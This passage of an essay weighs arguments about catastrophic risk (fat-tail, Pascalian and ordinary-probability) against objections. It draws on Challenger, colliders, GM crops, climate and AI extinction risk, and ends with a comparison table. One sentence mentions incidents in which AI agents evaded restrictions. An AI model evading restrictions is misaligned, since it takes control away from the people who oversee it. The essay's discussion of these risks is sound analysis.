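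Reasoning from the chance that a safety argument is flawed does not prove too much if people use it only to correct overconfident claims of safety. It shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not credible as an overall probability of catastrophe, but leaves open whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a trillion. Independent safety arguments reduce the problem, because three arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing have only a one-in-a-million chance of all failing, provided that they don't share a mistaken assumption.

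The correction also matters much less when the starting estimate is high. Ord and colleagues note that it might make the difference between 10% and 10.001%. It therefore adds almost nothing to Carlsmith's or Irving's case about AI.

### What developers say about their own work

In the Thing of Things post, Brennan proposes a simpler way to compare technologies, by asking each technology's developers whether it might kill everyone. People who work on electric aeroplanes, sodium-ion batteries, gene therapies or malaria vaccines would find the question ridiculous. Brennan writes that the engineers who would say yes work on nuclear bombs and bioengineering, which governments ought to regulate carefully. Many AI researchers also say that their technology might kill everyone.

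Brennan surveyed only the AI safety workers and guessed how the other groups would answer, but the guesses are safe. The test gives sensible results for the comparison cases. Plant scientists and particle physicists don't generally expect their work to end humanity, so the test clears modified crops and the collider as well as vaccines.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, also relies on expert warnings. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be for people to take it seriously. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk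 at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Price suggests that an acceptable risk of extinction from AI would be no higher than the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. The comparison is loose, because a rate per flight has no clear equivalent for AI, which people will not test in millions of separate trials. It would also be very hard to show that any new technology meets the standard, given what Ord and colleagues say about flawed arguments. Price avoids condemning every new technology by requiring credible experts to raise the alarm first.

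But experts' fear is not evidence of a mechanism. One of Gelman's readers, discussing modified crops, thought that controversy without a known cause of harm deserved no attention. Another pointed out that you can always find someone who believes that one thing might cause another, whatever the two things are. The *Challenger* engineers, by contrast, could name the part that would fail and the temperature that would make it fail.

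A warning is weaker evidence of danger when people often give false ones. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 new technologies could kill everyone, and that developers would warn about half of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. A warning then raises the probability of danger to about 1 in 200. If developers would warn about a quarter of the safe ones, the probability rises only to 1 in 5,000. Worried people choose to work in AI safety, so their warnings are closer to the second case. The answers AI researchers in general give when asked about the danger are better evidence, though many of them had thought little about it.

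The absence of fear is similarly limited as evidence. A reader of Gelman's blog noted that nuclear scientists underestimated the dangers of radiation for years, partly because their careers depended on the work. Brennan's test works best as a reason to look for a mechanism. For AI, Carlsmith and Irving describe mechanisms that people can examine. Incidents in which AI agents evaded restrictions support some steps in these accounts, but no incident shows that an AI system could or would kill everyone.

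### "It applies to every new technology"

The comparison cases support this objection to the Pascalian argument. The objection does not apply to the ordinary-probability argument as long as its probability estimate is based on more than the inability to rule out a disaster.

One form of the fat-tail argument is open to the objection that it would apply to every new technology. In Weitzman's theorem, ignorance alone makes a tail fat, and people are ignorant about every new technology. Weitzman partly answers this objection in his reply to Nordhaus, where he says that the great majority of cost-benefit problems have thin tails because even the worst outcome would affect only a small part of the world's welfare. An electric aeroplane, for example, can crash without threatening anyone outside its path, however little its designers know about it. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal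 Theorem*, also concludes that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations.

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Rupert Read, who wrote the precautionary principle paper with Taleb, responds to the objection that precaution would paralyse people. He argues that people must judge precaution "in the round", and that staying at home forever to avoid traffic would be reckless because lack of exercise is also dangerous. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he adds that people have to take many things for granted before they can investigate anything, so they need not consider every threat that is logically possible. This excuses them from worrying about pencils, but it doesn't settle whether a worry about black holes in a collider is mad or merely mistaken.

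### "Opposite tiny probabilities cancel"

This is a version of Diderot's objection to Pascal's wager, known as the many-gods objection because rival gods could promise opposite rewards. Philosophers disagree about how much it refutes. Craig Duncan argues that the usual, ambitious form of the objection fails but that a more modest form still defeats Pascal's standard wager. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers think the objection exposes a problem with the wager's formal structure, not its substance, and that people still have reason to pay special attention to infinite consequences.

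Leben weighs extinction caused by AI against extinction that AI could have prevented, and suggests a parallel with nuclear weapons. They might destroy humanity, but some people argue that they have also prevented a third world war. When the losses are finite, such dangers cancel only if they are equally probable. If building a certain AI system carries a 5% risk of extinction, and not building it adds one percentage point to the risk from everything else, then building it raises the total risk by about four percentage points.

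Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft, makes the same point about climate change. The philosopher Neil Manson had observed that cutting emissions might also end in catastrophe, through a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. Rendall replies that scientists understand how greenhouse gases cause warming and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous, but no comparable theory connects emissions cuts with nuclear war. A known mechanism therefore gives a reason to take one possible catastrophe more seriously than the other, in both fat-tail and ordinary-probability arguments.

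The Pascalian argument has no such mechanism. Rendall discusses television broadcasts, which might attract aliens who would destroy the Earth or save it from some other danger. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a difference of one in a trillion amounts to 10,000 lives in expectation, so the decision to broadcast would depend on a difference that nobody can estimate. Rendall is less troubled by this than most people would be, and suggests that modern technology may be more dangerous than people assume.

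### "Precautions have tails too"

Weitzman raises this objection himself, noting that nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor could all reduce climate change but that each has a bad tail of its own. Taleb and colleagues respond that, as a rule of thumb, stopping something dangerous is safer than adding a new intervention, because interventions in complex systems have unforeseen effects. They would therefore reject genetically modified crops as a remedy for hunger, and they compare using them this way to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They would rather the United States burn less corn as fuel.

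The precautionary principle helps when stopping a technology does little harm, but a ban can also lead to deaths. A reader of Gelman's blog cited a review which found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. Others said that a technology's benefits might be as large as its harms, and that the principle ignores the dangers of doing nothing. Gelman is sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof for a similar reason, since they can resemble a bet in which people count only one side. He still agrees with Taleb and colleagues that risks that would strike everyone at once should be treated differently from separate individual risks.

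The objection that precautions can also cause harm applies to all three arguments, but it does not refute an argument if the harms on both sides can be estimated. A pause in AI development, for example, might delay medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 10% can weigh those harms against the reduction in risk. That comparison isn't possible when the argument relies on a 10⁻²⁰ chance, because the pause itself could easily have a larger chance of causing a disaster.

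### "It demands unlimited sacrifice"

In a discussion of the dismal theorem, Nordhaus gives a practical test for whether an argument has this flaw. Suppose officials must decide how far from an earthquake fault people may build. They first plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and settle on 100 metres, then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, rare earthquakes matter little. If it keeps changing for a while and then settles, they matter a lot but the problem has an answer. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, there is no best policy.

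Nordhaus calls this last case strong tail dominance. It always occurs in the Pascalian argument, because however small the probability, one can imagine a loss large enough to outweigh it, but it occurs in the fat-tail argument only under special assumptions, such as a tail index of 1 or less with no cap on the loss. Rendall quotes Nordhaus's warning that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe.

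The ordinary-probability argument can require large sacrifices. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 to each person. But the sacrifice it can justify is limited, and shrinks in proportion if a measure removes only part of the risk. Shulman and Thornley direct their objection about extreme sacrifices at arguments that count all future generations.

### "The numbers are invented"

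This is the strongest objection to the ordinary-probability argument as applied to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts is a detailed version of it. Price answers that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Price is right, but the engineers could examine the seals and learn from earlier launches, whereas forecasters of human extinction have no earlier cases.

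The objection that the probabilities are invented is weak against fat-tail arguments where good records exist, as for asteroids, and strong where they don't. Weitzman calls his own estimates of extreme warming "wildly-uncertain" and crude, but he denies that this is a reason to ignore them, because an economist who cuts off the tail has also invented a number, zero. The objection applies to claims of safety too. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ for a collider disaster is based on no more data than many estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

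Imprecise estimates weaken the Pascalian argument far more than an argument based on larger probabilities. If an estimate of 5% is too high by a factor of ten, the risk is still 0.5%, and many precautions remain worthwhile. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ could be wrong by a factor of a trillion without anyone being able to tell.

### The objections compared

The table gives the effect of each objection on each argument.

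| Objection | Fat-tail argument | Pascalian argument | Ordinary-probability argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It applies to every new technology | Succeeds only if ignorance is the sole evidence for a fat tail | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the probability rests on "nobody can rule it out" |
| Opposite tiny probabilities cancel | Fails where a record or mechanism shows which danger is greater | Leaves no usable answer | Fails if one danger is clearly more probable |
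| Precautions have tails too | Requires a comparison of both tails | Succeeds, because nobody can make the comparison | Requires an estimate of the net change in risk |
| It demands unlimited sacrifice | Succeeds only if the expected loss has no limit | Succeeds | Fails, although the demands can be large |
| The numbers are invented | Weak for asteroids, strong for AI | Succeeds | Strong for AI, but a tenfold error may not change the decision |
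| Experts' fear is not evidence of a mechanism | Does not apply, because the argument relies on records | Does not apply, because the argument needs no evidence | Succeeds where experts' opinions are the only support |
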